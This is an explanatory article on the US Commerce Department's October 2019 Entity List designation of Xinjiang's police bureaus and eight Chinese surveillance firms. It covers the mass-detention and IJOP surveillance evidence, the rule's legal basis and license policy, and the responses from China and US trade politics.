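# The October 2019 US Entity List designation of the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and 19 subordinate agencies

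## Xinjiang's police, their surveillance system and US export controls before October 2019

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding the police authority of Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, to its Entity List, along with 19 bodies under that authority and eight Chinese technology companies. Nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign parties on this list without a license. The department said it listed them for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

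### The police

The Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region (XUAR) has the same rank as a Chinese province. Police authorities in China are ordinarily called "public security bureaus". Xinjiang has a regional bureau, a bureau for each prefecture or large city, and one for each county, all under the national Ministry of Public Security. The Communist Party directs the police through its own committees. Chen Quanguo was Xinjiang's Party secretary from 2016 to 2021, and his deputy Zhu Hailun was the region's top security official in 2017.

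The Commerce Department's list extends down the police hierarchy as far as the prefectures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), refers to eighteen "municipal and county" bureaus, but it names no ordinary county bureau. Fourteen of the eighteen are the bureaus of Xinjiang's fourteen prefectures and prefecture-level cities, from Urumqi, the capital, to Kashgar and Hotan in the south. The nineteenth subordinate agency is the Xinjiang Police College.

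The remaining four bureaus belong to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state body that governs several cities in the region. They are its central bureau and the bureaus of three of its cities, Shihezi, Tumushuke and Wujiaqu. The rule lists them as subordinate to the regional bureau, although the XPCC runs its own police alongside the regional force.

The best evidence of what each level did comes from the Xinjiang Police Files, tens of thousands of documents and photographs that an anonymous hacker took from the computers of two county bureaus, Konasheher in Kashgar and Tekes in Ili. Adrian Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, describes an August 2017 plan in which the Ili prefecture bureau told its officers to escort detainees in shackles and hoods that covered the whole face. The county bureaus guarded the camps. At one camp in Konasheher, 54 regular officers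 and 280 auxiliaries guarded 3,722 detainees in 2018.

Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, and he concedes that someone could plant forged files to discredit research on Xinjiang. He checked the cache against satellite images, public tenders and earlier leaks, and a group of 13 media outlets made its own checks. A forgery on that scale seems very unlikely.

### The detention campaign

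In 2009, riots in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The government responded with what it called the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism, and with bans on beards, veils and many forms of prayer. In 2017 it began detaining people en masse in camps without trial.

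Formal arrests, which don't include detentions in the camps, also rose. In his opening statement at a July 2018 hearing, published as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Surveillance, Suppression, and Mass Detention* (2019), Senator Marco Rubio cited a rights group's finding that Xinjiang, with 1.5 percent of China's population, accounted for 21 percent of the country's formal arrests in 2017.

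China has published no count of the people in the camps, so every total is an outside estimate:

- In May 2018 Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, who chaired the commission, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, cited reports of between 500,000 and a million.
- In November 2018 Scott Busby of the State Department gave a range of at least 800,000 to possibly "a couple of million", citing US intelligence assessments.
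- Zenz first estimated 1.1 million. By early April 2019 he had raised this to 1.5 million, or just under one in six of the region's Muslim adults. Radio Free Asia's *US Lawmakers Demand Sanctions on China Over Rights Abuses of Uyghurs* gives both of his figures, as well as Busby's.
- After July 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, used the figure of more than one million since April 2017.

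Zenz's estimate of 1.5 million covers everyone who was or had been in a camp, while other estimates seem to count only the people inside at one time. The firmest figure is for one county, Konasheher, where police spreadsheets list about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population. Zenz used them to calculate that 12.3 to 12.7 percent of ethnic minority adults there were in re-education, detention or prison in 2018. The same rate across Xinjiang would have meant around 1.1 million people, including prisoners. One heavily Uyghur county cannot represent the whole region, but its figure makes the estimates of about a million look reasonable.

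The Chinese government at first denied that the camps existed. In October 2018 the region's governor, Shohrat Zakir, acknowledged what he called "professional vocational training institutions", meant to de-radicalize people with terrorist or extremist leanings. In a March 2019 white paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. In another, published in August 2019, it credited the centers with three years without terrorist attacks.

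The camps' operating manual is hard to reconcile with this account. The manual, which Zhu Hailun approved in November 2017, is the main document in the China Cables, a set of secret papers that ICIJ obtained. It requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors, keep people for at least a year and escort anyone who leaves because of illness. It also requires a weekly phone call home, a rule that many camps ignored, judging by former detainees' testimony. The Chinese government called the papers "pure fabrication and fake news", and its embassy in London said that trainees could go home regularly.

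Outsiders can hardly test the claim about terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published on May 2, 2019, points out that the government tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang and that Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to include an "abnormal" beard.

### How the police platform picks people out

Xinjiang's police get many of the names they investigate from a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The Public Security Bureau manages it, and a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) supplied it.

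Most public knowledge of how the police surveillance system works comes from a phone app that officers use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code for the rest, but they could not examine the central system.

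The platform collects data from cameras, some of them with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the unique addresses of phones and computers. At some checkpoints, "data doors" read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. Since July 2016, drivers have had to swipe an identity card to buy gasoline, and the platform appears to receive those records, along with data on electricity use and parcel deliveries. During home visits or street checks, the app prompts officials to enter a person's height, blood type, car color, religious practice and political affiliation, and it links everything to the person's national identity number.

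The platform then flags departures from what its designers treated as normal. Much of this seems to work by simple conditional rules, such as calling for an investigation if the person buying gasoline is not the car's registered owner. Other triggers include a phone that has gone "off-grid", a long stay abroad, or a relative who has a new phone number. The app also has officers record any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. Most of this behavior is legal in China.

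When the platform flags someone, an officer receives an order that the app calls an "investigative mission". If a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, the officer receives the dates and the meter reading, goes to ask why, and picks a reason from a menu that includes "renovation", "farmer" and new domestic appliances. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate in depth and reports the decision through the app. When the platform matches a person passing through a checkpoint to its lists, the source code provides for three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest the person immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a mall about a week after police had released him from detention. Officers advised him to stay away from public places.

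One of the China Cables shows how often a flag ended in detention during a single week, which the app cannot show. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) is an English translation of a police briefing on four southern prefectures. Between June 19 and 25, 2017, the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them (nearly two-thirds) to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed 706 (fewer than 3 percent) in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508.

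A screening could begin with a very large number of people. Another briefing, ICIJ's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), describes a screening of 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Kuai Ya (Zapya in English), because some extremists had used it to spread violent videos.

Observers disagree about how sophisticated the system is. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who vouched for the leaked papers, described it to ICIJ as a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgment. Human Rights Watch found mostly simple rules and suspected that the authorities had oversold their technology. Its view deserves more weight because it is based on the app's code, but only for the part of the system that the app exposes. Officers also still had considerable discretion, since Bulletin No. 14 tells them to visit homes, question people and enter anyone they find unreliable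 into the platform.

Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of Megvii, one of the eight firms that Commerce later listed. After Megvii objected, the group confirmed that the Face++ code in the app did not work and corrected itself.

Only some of this evidence was public when Commerce acted. Human Rights Watch had first described the platform in February 2018, and its study of the app came out five months before the rule. In October 2019, the public case rested on the app, tender documents, satellite images and the testimony of people who had left. The count of flags that led to camps became public seven weeks later, in the China Cables. *The Karakax List*, Zenz's study of a later leak, dates their publication to November 24, 2019. The Xinjiang Police Files followed in 2022.

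### What US law already controlled

The Entity List restricts what foreign parties can receive. An exporter needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a listed party the items its entry covers, as does anyone in a third country who re-exports US-controlled goods to that party. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which parties to list. BIS rules require a majority vote to add a party and a unanimous vote to remove one.

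Under the Global Magnitsky Act, which members of Congress wanted to use against Chen Quanguo, the Treasury can freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with that person. An import ban stops goods at the US border. A party on the Entity List, by contrast, keeps its bank accounts, may still sell to Americans, and can still buy foreign products that US export rules do not cover.

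After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, Congress passed a law, in force from February 1990, that suspended licenses for exports of crime control and detection equipment to China. Later official accounts describe a less strict policy. Anthony Christino, a BIS director, told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China in July 2018 that the government considered most applications to export such equipment favorably, case by case, unless they involved civil disorder, a region of concern or evidence of human rights violations. He said it generally refused applications for countries that the State Department had identified as violators. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* (2020) states that crime control equipment needs a license for China but faces no presumption of denial.

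Few companies applied. Christino counted 25 applications for China in 2017, of which 21 were to return defective goods to their Chinese makers, and nine denials, covering stun guns, pepper spray and voiceprint software among other things. (Those figures add up to more than 25, so either some of the returns were among the denials or he misspoke.)

The larger gap was outside the crime control rules. Most ordinary commercial goods have no specific control code and fall into a class called EAR99. Exporters could send these goods to China without a license unless they were meant for weapons of mass destruction or the buyer was on a restricted list. So if Commerce wanted to stop the Xinjiang police from buying everyday American technology, it had to add them to such a list.

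### The road to the listing

Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith raised that idea in a letter to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross dated May 9, 2018. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China published the letter six days later in *Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology* (2018). Rubio and Smith asked how Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company, had been able to sell DNA sequencers to Chinese police, and whether the Commerce Department was discussing limits on "Xinjiang Public Security and related entities" as buyers.

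In July, Christino testified that Commerce was reviewing whether it had enough evidence for further restrictions on Xinjiang's police, and that information from the commission had prompted the review, according to the two chairs' next letter, dated September 12, 2018 (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Chairs Urge Commerce Secretary to Expand U.S. “Entity List”*, 2018). This time the chairs explicitly asked Commerce to add state security bodies in Xinjiang and businesses profiting from the region's security spending to the Entity List. They also asked for a presumption of denial for technology that would significantly help police surveillance anywhere in China.

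After months without action, a larger group wrote on April 3, 2019 to Ross and the secretaries of State and the Treasury, "disappointed" that the administration had imposed no sanctions over Xinjiang. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Joint letter urging swift action on the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act* lists 24 senators and 19 representatives among the signers. They asked Commerce to add Xinjiang's public security agencies to the Entity List, along with the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Xinjiang* (2019). A month later Human Rights Watch also called for export controls and named CETC. The October rule covered the police and both camera makers but not CETC.

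On May 16, 2019, Commerce added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List, citing charges that it had evaded US sanctions on Iran. Within a week, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering adding Hikvision, and Bloomberg reported that it was discussing as many as five surveillance companies. On September 11, the Senate passed the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act by unanimous consent. The House had not yet voted on the bill when Commerce announced the Xinjiang listings on October 7, so the department acted under export control powers it already had.

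## What the October 2019 rule did

Richard Ashooh, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, signed the rule on Monday, October 7, 2019. Commerce filed it with the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations, at 4:15 that afternoon and announced the listings the same day. The rule took effect when it was published on Wednesday, October 9, so exporters had less than two days' notice.

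US agencies must normally publish a draft regulation, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts export control rules from these requirements, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that exemption. BIS published no estimate of what the rule would cost American suppliers.

Under a savings clause, a shipment that a carrier was taking to the port on October 9 to fill an actual order could continue under the old rules. Goods still in a warehouse that day needed a license.

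Exporters got no other transition period. After listing Huawei in May, Commerce quickly issued a temporary general license that let some telecommunications business with the company continue, partly for the sake of rural American phone networks. In *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), the law firm Morrison Foerster considered a similar license unlikely for the newly listed organizations because they had a much smaller presence in the United States.

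### The legal basis

ECRA gives BIS its main powers, but BIS listed the police under an older provision, section 744.11(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It allows the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that controls the list, to add a party when "specific and articulable facts" give the committee good reason to think that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so later. This standard is far lower than what a prosecutor would have to prove in court.

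The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting contrary to the national security* (2014), which was still in force in October 2019, includes five examples of such activities:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the military of a state that the US government has designated as a sponsor of terrorism
- making or transferring conventional weapons against US interests
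- obstructing US checks on how a buyer uses exported goods
- conduct that risks violating the EAR

None of the listed examples concerns a government's treatment of its own people. The list is only illustrative, so the committee could act on other grounds. BIS did not add human rights to the section until 2023, after the textile company Esquel had challenged the section's use on human rights grounds in court.

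The committee seems to have adapted the fifth example, which covers conduct so concerning that reviewing exports in advance would help BIS "prevent violations of the EAR". The October rule has nearly the same sentence, except that advance review would help BIS keep US-controlled items "from being used in activities contrary to the foreign policy of the United States". BIS therefore did not have to accuse the police or the companies of breaking US export rules, and it made no such accusation.

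General guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports this broad reading. Its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) state that section 744.11 can apply even when a party's conduct does not involve US-controlled items. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), however, the October 2019 rule was apparently the first time BIS had listed companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve such items. BIS had created the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction.

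BIS did not publish the committee's vote to add the 28 parties. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), removal from the list requires a unanimous vote, so any member agency can block it. A listed party can apply for removal in writing, in English, with supporting documents. The committee then has 30 days to review the request, and the restrictions stay in place in the meantime.

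Section 744.11 allows BIS to remove a party from the Entity List if it has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it. The Xinjiang police would therefore have to convince every agency on the committee that they had permanently given up mass detention and surveillance of Muslims.

### The accusation

BIS gave its reasons in a single paragraph. The committee determined that the police bodies "are engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the eight companies "are enabling" those activities. It described all 28 entities as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's repression, surveillance and arbitrary mass detention of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

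BIS published no evidence against any individual entity. It cited no contract, incident or outside report, and it did not mention the police surveillance platform. The committee said it had made the required finding for each of the 28 entities, but the rule does not include the "specific and articulable facts" behind those findings.

This matters more for the companies and the Xinjiang Police College than for the main police bureaus, because Human Rights Watch and others had already published evidence of what Xinjiang's police were doing. Nothing in the rule explains how a police academy was "engaging in" abuses, other than by training the officers.

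The difference between "engaging in" and "enabling" had no practical effect, since BIS put all 28 under identical restrictions.

### The 20 police bodies

The regional bureau comes first: the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region (XUAR) People's Government Public Security Bureau, in Urumqi. The 19 bodies under it are as follows, with the rule's spelling in parentheses where it differs from the usual one:

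- **Four prefecture-level cities:** Urumqi, Karamay (Kelamayi), Turpan (Turfan) and Hami.
- **Five prefectures:** Aksu, Altay, Hotan (Hetian), Kashgar and Tacheng.
- **Five autonomous prefectures:** Bayingolin, Bortala (Boertala), Changji, Ili (Yili) and Kizilsu (Kezilesu).
- **Four bureaus of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC):** its central bureau and those of Shihezi, Tumushuke and Wujiaqu.
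- **One school:** the Xinjiang Police College.

The first three groups match Xinjiang's 14 prefecture-level divisions, with one doubtful case. BIS listed the "Altay Municipality" bureau, and Altay is the name of both a prefecture and the smaller city that is its seat.

BIS most likely meant the list to cover all 14 divisions. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), written for the law firm's clients, adds Chinese names that make Altay, Aksu and Tacheng city bureaus, which would leave three prefectures uncovered. But the firm probably translated the names back from English, since it gives the wrong first character for Wujiaqu and makes Tacheng a city where BIS wrote "Prefecture".

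The rule's coverage of the XPCC is less complete. The XPCC also governed other cities in 2019, including Aral and Beitun, and BIS did not explain why it named only three.

### Bureaus that the rule does not name

The list omits ordinary county bureaus, which is a significant gap because county police guarded the camps. BIS has published no guidance on police hierarchies, so exporters have to rely on its general guidance, which seems to be written for companies. A branch or operating division of a listed entity is subject to the same restrictions because it is part of that entity. A legally distinct affiliate is not subject to them unless it acts as an agent or front for the listed entity. Hogan Lovells described the same distinction in October 2019.

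It is unclear on which side of this line a county bureau falls. The Konasheher bureau, for example, answers to the Kashgar prefecture bureau, which makes it look like a branch. But a county police bureau in China is also a department of the county government, which makes it look separate. The committee's own approach points the same way: it would hardly have needed to name 14 prefecture-level bureaus if listing the regional bureau had automatically covered them. (It may simply have wanted to spare exporters the guesswork.)

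The county bureaus probably fall outside the listing, but a careful exporter would not rely on that, because goods sold to a county bureau could easily end up with the prefecture police. BIS tells exporters to check for this kind of diversion, and they can ask it for an advisory opinion.

A listing does not extend to a parent body unless the entry includes it, and these entries do not include the national Ministry of Public Security. The rule therefore did not restrict sales to the ministry.

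### The eight companies

BIS did not describe the companies' products, but most of the eight are well known. The addresses in the table come from the rule.

| Company | What it makes | Addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hikvision | Surveillance cameras and recorders | Hangzhou, Urumqi |
| Dahua Technology | Surveillance cameras and recorders | Hangzhou, Urumqi |
| SenseTime | Facial recognition and other image-analysis software | Beijing |
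| Megvii | Facial recognition software, including Face++ | Beijing |
| Yitu | Facial recognition software | Shanghai |
| iFlytek | Speech and voice recognition software | Hefei |
| Meiya Pico | Forensic tools for extracting data from phones and computers | Xiamen, Urumqi, Kashgar |
| Yixin Science and Technology | Appears to sell network security systems | Beijing, Urumqi |

Four of the eight companies have an address in Xinjiang. Meiya Pico and Yixin have offices on the same street in Urumqi as the regional police headquarters. Their location doesn't prove anything about what they sold, but addresses are the only information BIS published about each company individually, apart from names and aliases.

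### The license policy

Since October 9, 2019, anyone sending an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to one of the 28 listed entities has needed a license. This applies whether the listed entity is the buyer, the end user or only a consignee along the way, so a sale to the police through an unlisted dealer still requires a license. The requirement also covers transfers within China. None of the usual license exceptions, such as the one for low-value shipments, is available.

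For nearly everything, BIS applies a presumption of denial. It reviews applications case by case, with no such presumption, for eight Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) and a few everyday protective goods:

| Code | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1A004.c | Detectors for biological agents, chemical weapons and radioactive materials |
| 1D003 | Software for those detectors |
| 1A004.d | Electronic equipment that detects tiny traces of explosives |
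| 2A983 | Other equipment for detecting explosives or detonators |
| 2D983, 2E983 | Software and technology for that equipment |
| 1A995 | Personal radiation meters, and protective or detection gear for civil industries such as mining and medicine |
| 1A999.a | Other equipment for detecting and measuring radiation |
| Some EAR99 goods | Consumer and medical items that protect against chemical or biological agents, such as surgical masks, latex gloves and disinfectant soap |

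BIS did not explain this selection. These goods mostly protect people from bombs, poisons, radiation and infection, and they would be of little use for tracking or detaining anyone. However, the committee did not extend case-by-case review to all protective gear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2021) control list puts gas masks, including those that protect against tear gas, under 1A004.a and protective suits under 1A004.b. Neither code is on the case-by-case list, so both face a presumption of denial, perhaps because the committee did not want to equip riot police.

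Hughes Hubbard wrote that a listing with these terms "effectively amounts to a U.S. trade embargo". This is roughly accurate for American exports, but the listed parties can still sell to Americans.

Under BIS's guidance on listed universities, the institution's restrictions also apply to its employees. They don't apply to students, though BIS wants exporters to be cautious with them. If BIS treats the Xinjiang Police College as a university, an American company would need a license to send a laptop to an instructor there but not necessarily to a cadet.

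### Three sales to the Kashgar police

Suppose that the Kashgar Prefecture Public Security Bureau wants to buy a laboratory instrument, an explosives detector and a surveillance camera.

The rule changed the most for the laboratory instrument, an EAR99 item made by an American company. Before October 9, 2019, the company could normally have shipped it to the listed agencies without a license. From that date, it needed one and had to overcome a presumption of denial. A distributor in Shanghai that already had the instrument in stock needed a license too, because a US-made item stays subject to the EAR wherever it is.

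The rule changed little for an American company selling the police an explosives trace detector, which falls under 1A004.d. A license was already required to sell the detector to any buyer in China, for national security and regional stability reasons. The company still needs one, and BIS weighs the application case by case. BIS could approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limiting where the police may use the detector.

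**The camera.** A South Korean company makes the camera and sells it for $1,000. It contains $400 worth of American parts: $300 of ordinary EAR99 components and a $100 chip of a type that needs a license for China. Whether the sale needs a US license depends on the de minimis rule, which exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. The threshold for China is 25 percent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*. The share is

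controlled US content ÷ price of the finished product × 100.

Only the chip counts, so the controlled share is $100 of $1,000, or 10 percent. The camera is therefore not subject to the EAR, and the South Korean company can sell it to the Kashgar police without a US license. If the controlled chips were worth $300, the share would be 30 percent, and the company would need a license, with a presumption of denial.

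EAR99 parts don't count because the calculation depends on the destination country and not on the buyer, even though an American company would need a license to send those same parts to the Kashgar police. The Bureau of Industry and Security currently instructs companies not to use part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List, to decide which parts count. An article on JD Supra (2019), a legal news site, pointed out the same gap after the Huawei listing and warned that counting EAR99 parts would restrict "an enormous number of foreign-made goods".

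There are exceptions. Some military components count at any value when the product is going to China, as does some American encryption technology. A few foreign products are subject to the EAR even if they contain no American parts, because they are made directly from certain US technology. American software is exempt only when it comes with the product, so a later update to the camera's US-made software could require its own license.

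Listing the companies along with the police narrowed this gap somewhat. American suppliers now need a license to sell even an EAR99 component to Hikvision or Dahua. But the rule does not prevent the Kashgar police from buying a Hikvision camera built without American parts or technology.

### Commerce's reasons

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave two reasons for the rule in the department's announcement. He said the government "cannot and will not tolerate the brutal suppression of ethnic minorities within China" and wanted to keep American technology from being "used to repress defenseless minority populations". He did not name any American product that the police had used, although members of Congress had asked him about Thermo Fisher's DNA sequencers 17 months earlier.

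In its formal finding, Commerce cited only foreign policy as grounds for listing the Xinjiang police and the eight companies, whereas it had also cited national security when it listed Huawei. On October 8 the State Department added visa restrictions on Chinese officials it believed responsible for, or complicit in, the detention or abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang.

The announcement came a few days before China's vice premier, Liu He, was due in Washington for trade talks. Commerce officials denied any connection, though Morrison Foerster thought there might be one. The rule's docket number begins with 190925, which looks like a date. If it is, BIS had opened the file by September 25, almost two weeks before the announcement. That would be weak evidence that BIS did not improvise the listings for the talks, but Commerce could still have chosen the day of the announcement with the talks in mind.

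## How China, the listed companies and rights groups responded

On October 8, the day after the announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang called the listing interference in China's internal affairs and a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations. He said that Xinjiang had no human rights problem of the kind the United States claimed, and that Washington should "correct its mistakes at once" and withdraw the decision. The ministry's official English transcript is *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2019* (2019).

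Geng said the government's policies in Xinjiang were counter-terrorism and de-radicalization measures that complied with Chinese law and had the support of "all 25 million people" there. That is roughly the region's entire population, so he was counting people held in the camps as supporters. When a reporter asked about surveillance in "reeducation camps", Geng objected to the term and said that only a few countries, all biased against China's development, were concerned.

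China's Commerce Ministry asked the US the same day to remove the 28 entities from the list "as soon as possible". It repeated the government's claim that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests, according to *China firmly opposes US inclusion of 28 Chinese entities in 'Entity List'* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

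A third body, the National Anti-Terrorism Leading Group Office, complained in an October 9 statement that the listing had damaged cooperation between Chinese and US law enforcement agencies. *Anti-terror body sends warning to US over interference* (Cui, 2019) reports the complaint but gives no example of such cooperation.

Some Chinese internet users were puzzled. One asked on Weibo what Xinjiang's police had "done internationally" to interest the US Commerce Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits China over human rights* (2019).

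### The argument over sovereignty

China's argument from sovereignty is stronger than its denials, and it does not depend on what happened in the camps. States are legal equals, so one government has no general authority to judge how another polices its own territory. The United States penalized Chinese police agencies under a US statute, on the decision of a committee of US officials. It had no international ruling to support the decision and published no evidence against any individual bureau. China's Commerce Ministry made part of this argument when it complained that Washington had "frequently imposed unilateral sanctions on Chinese entities according to its domestic law".

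The argument is strongest where the rule applies outside US territory, such as when a dealer in Shanghai sells American goods to the Kashgar police. China usually calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". The Chinese Ministry of Commerce used the term in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, its response to a later round of listings in October 2025.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the United States was keeping its own technology from people who would use it for repression. This answers much of China's charge of interference, because no country has to supply another country's police with equipment, and the rule did not order the Xinjiang police to do anything. By ratifying the UN Convention against Torture, China also accepted that its treatment of prisoners is not purely an internal matter.

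Ross's answer is weaker for goods that have already left the United States. It also does not address the anti-terrorism office's charge of double standards. The Los Angeles Times similarly argued that the US government had often ignored serious abuses by its allies. That is a fair criticism of US policy, but it does not affect whether the accusations about Xinjiang were true.

### "Stay tuned"

On October 8 a reporter asked Geng whether China might retaliate. Bloomberg's *China Tells U.S. to ‘Stay Tuned’ for Retaliation* (2019) reported that he answered "stay tuned" and took this as a signal that China would hit back. In the official English transcript, Geng asks the reporter, "are you looking forward to them?", referring to possible countermeasures, and adds, "Please follow up on this."

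The two versions probably translate the same remark. "Stay tuned" is a reasonable translation, but it sounds more like a promise than the official one. Geng also said "Please follow up on it" at the same briefing when a reporter asked about President Xi Jinping's expected trip to India, so he seems to have used the phrase whenever he had nothing to announce.

He announced nothing the next day either. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2019* (2019) records that China had lodged "solemn representations", its term for a formal diplomatic protest.

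On both days reporters also asked about the Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist that China's Commerce Ministry had announced on May 31, 2019, two weeks after the US listed Huawei. It was meant for foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons, so an American chipmaker might have been put on it for obeying the October rule. Geng said that the list was "going through internal procedures" and that the government would make it public soon.

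China's Ministry of Commerce published the rules for its Unreliable Entity List on September 19, 2020, more than 11 months after the US designation. They allow China to fine foreign companies, restrict their trade and investment, and bar their staff from the country. The first companies China listed, in February 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, both over arms sales to Taiwan.

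China does not appear to have announced any countermeasure tied to the October 2019 rule. It may have retaliated quietly, for instance by delaying permits for American companies, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Visa restrictions

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the visa restrictions on October 8 to "complement" the Entity List additions (DW, *US restricts China official visas over Xinjiang*, 2019). They targeted government and Communist Party officials (Pompeo, 2019) and could also apply to their families.

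In his announcement, Pompeo called on China to end the repression, release everyone it had arbitrarily detained and stop pressuring Chinese Muslims abroad to return. Commerce had made no demands in its rule.

The State Department said it could not release the officials' names, according to The Hill's *US imposes visa restrictions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang human rights abuses* (2019). DW considered Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Party secretary, a possible target. Without names, outsiders could not tell whether the visa restrictions affected him or anyone in the listed police bureaus. Reporters asked Geng twice on October 9 whether China knew which officials were on the list, and he did not answer.

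### The trade talks

US officials denied that the listings were connected to the trade talks due to start on October 10. A Commerce Department spokesman called the two "unrelated", and White House trade adviser Peter Navarro said the initiative had come from Commerce, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Navarro*.

Two Chinese scholars linked the designation to the trade talks. Song Guoyou of Fudan University told the Los Angeles Times that announcing the decision as Vice Premier Liu He was heading to Washington was "a way of exerting pressure". Wang Yong of Peking University suspected that Trump would give up the human rights measures if he needed a trade deal before the 2020 election.

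The talks went ahead on October 10 and 11. On the second day, with Liu beside him in the Oval Office, Trump announced a "phase one" deal in principle. He said China would raise its purchases of American farm products to between $40 billion and $50 billion a year. In return, the United States suspended a plan to raise tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods from 25 to 30 percent on October 15.

Trump was less careful than his officials to keep the two subjects apart. According to the White House transcript, when a reporter asked whether Hong Kong and the Uyghurs had come up in the talks, Trump discussed only Hong Kong. When another asked whether he would stop adding Chinese companies to the blacklist, he replied, "We'll be looking at the blacklist," and said that the government would decide which companies belonged on it.

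The United States and China signed the phase one trade deal on January 15, 2020 (White House, *Remarks With Vice Premier Liu He of China*, 2020). The Xinjiang listings stayed in force, so Trump did not give them up in the deal.

### Did trade delay US action on Xinjiang?

There is good evidence that it did, although much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials:

- **Autumn 2018:** The administration was close to sanctioning senior Chinese officials and entities over the camps but shelved the idea to protect the trade talks, according to the BBC's *Trump held off sanctioning Chinese over Uighurs to pursue trade deal*.
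- **May 2019:** The White House prepared sanctions on surveillance companies, then held them back because of the trade negotiations, Bloomberg reported.
- **June 2019:** The administration planned to announce the measures alongside a speech by Vice President Mike Pence on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. It postponed the speech so that Trump could secure a meeting with Xi in Osaka, again according to Bloomberg. Gan and Churchill, in *US sanctions over Xinjiang’s Uygur internment camps are ‘ready to go’*, cite sources who blamed the delay on Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin.
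- **June 2020:** Trump confirmed part of this himself. Asked why he had not imposed Treasury sanctions over the camps, he replied that "we were in the middle of a major trade deal". The interview is in Axios' *Trump held off on Xinjiang sanctions for China trade deal*.

Trump's answer is the best of this evidence because he gave it on the record and it reflected poorly on him. But he was talking about Treasury sanctions, not the Entity List.

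The former national security adviser John Bolton alleged in his memoir that Trump had told Xi to go ahead with building the camps. He also wrote that a similar remark, reported by another official, meant the administration could "cross repression of the Uighurs off our list" of reasons for sanctions while trade talks continued. Both passages appear in WHYY's *Trump told China to ‘go ahead’ with prison camps*. Trump denies giving Xi his approval. Commerce issued the October rule during the trade negotiations, so they did not block every measure.

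Trade aims therefore seem to have delayed the company listings by about five months. It is less clear that they delayed the police listings, because Bloomberg describes the May package as aimed at surveillance companies and does not mention police bureaus.

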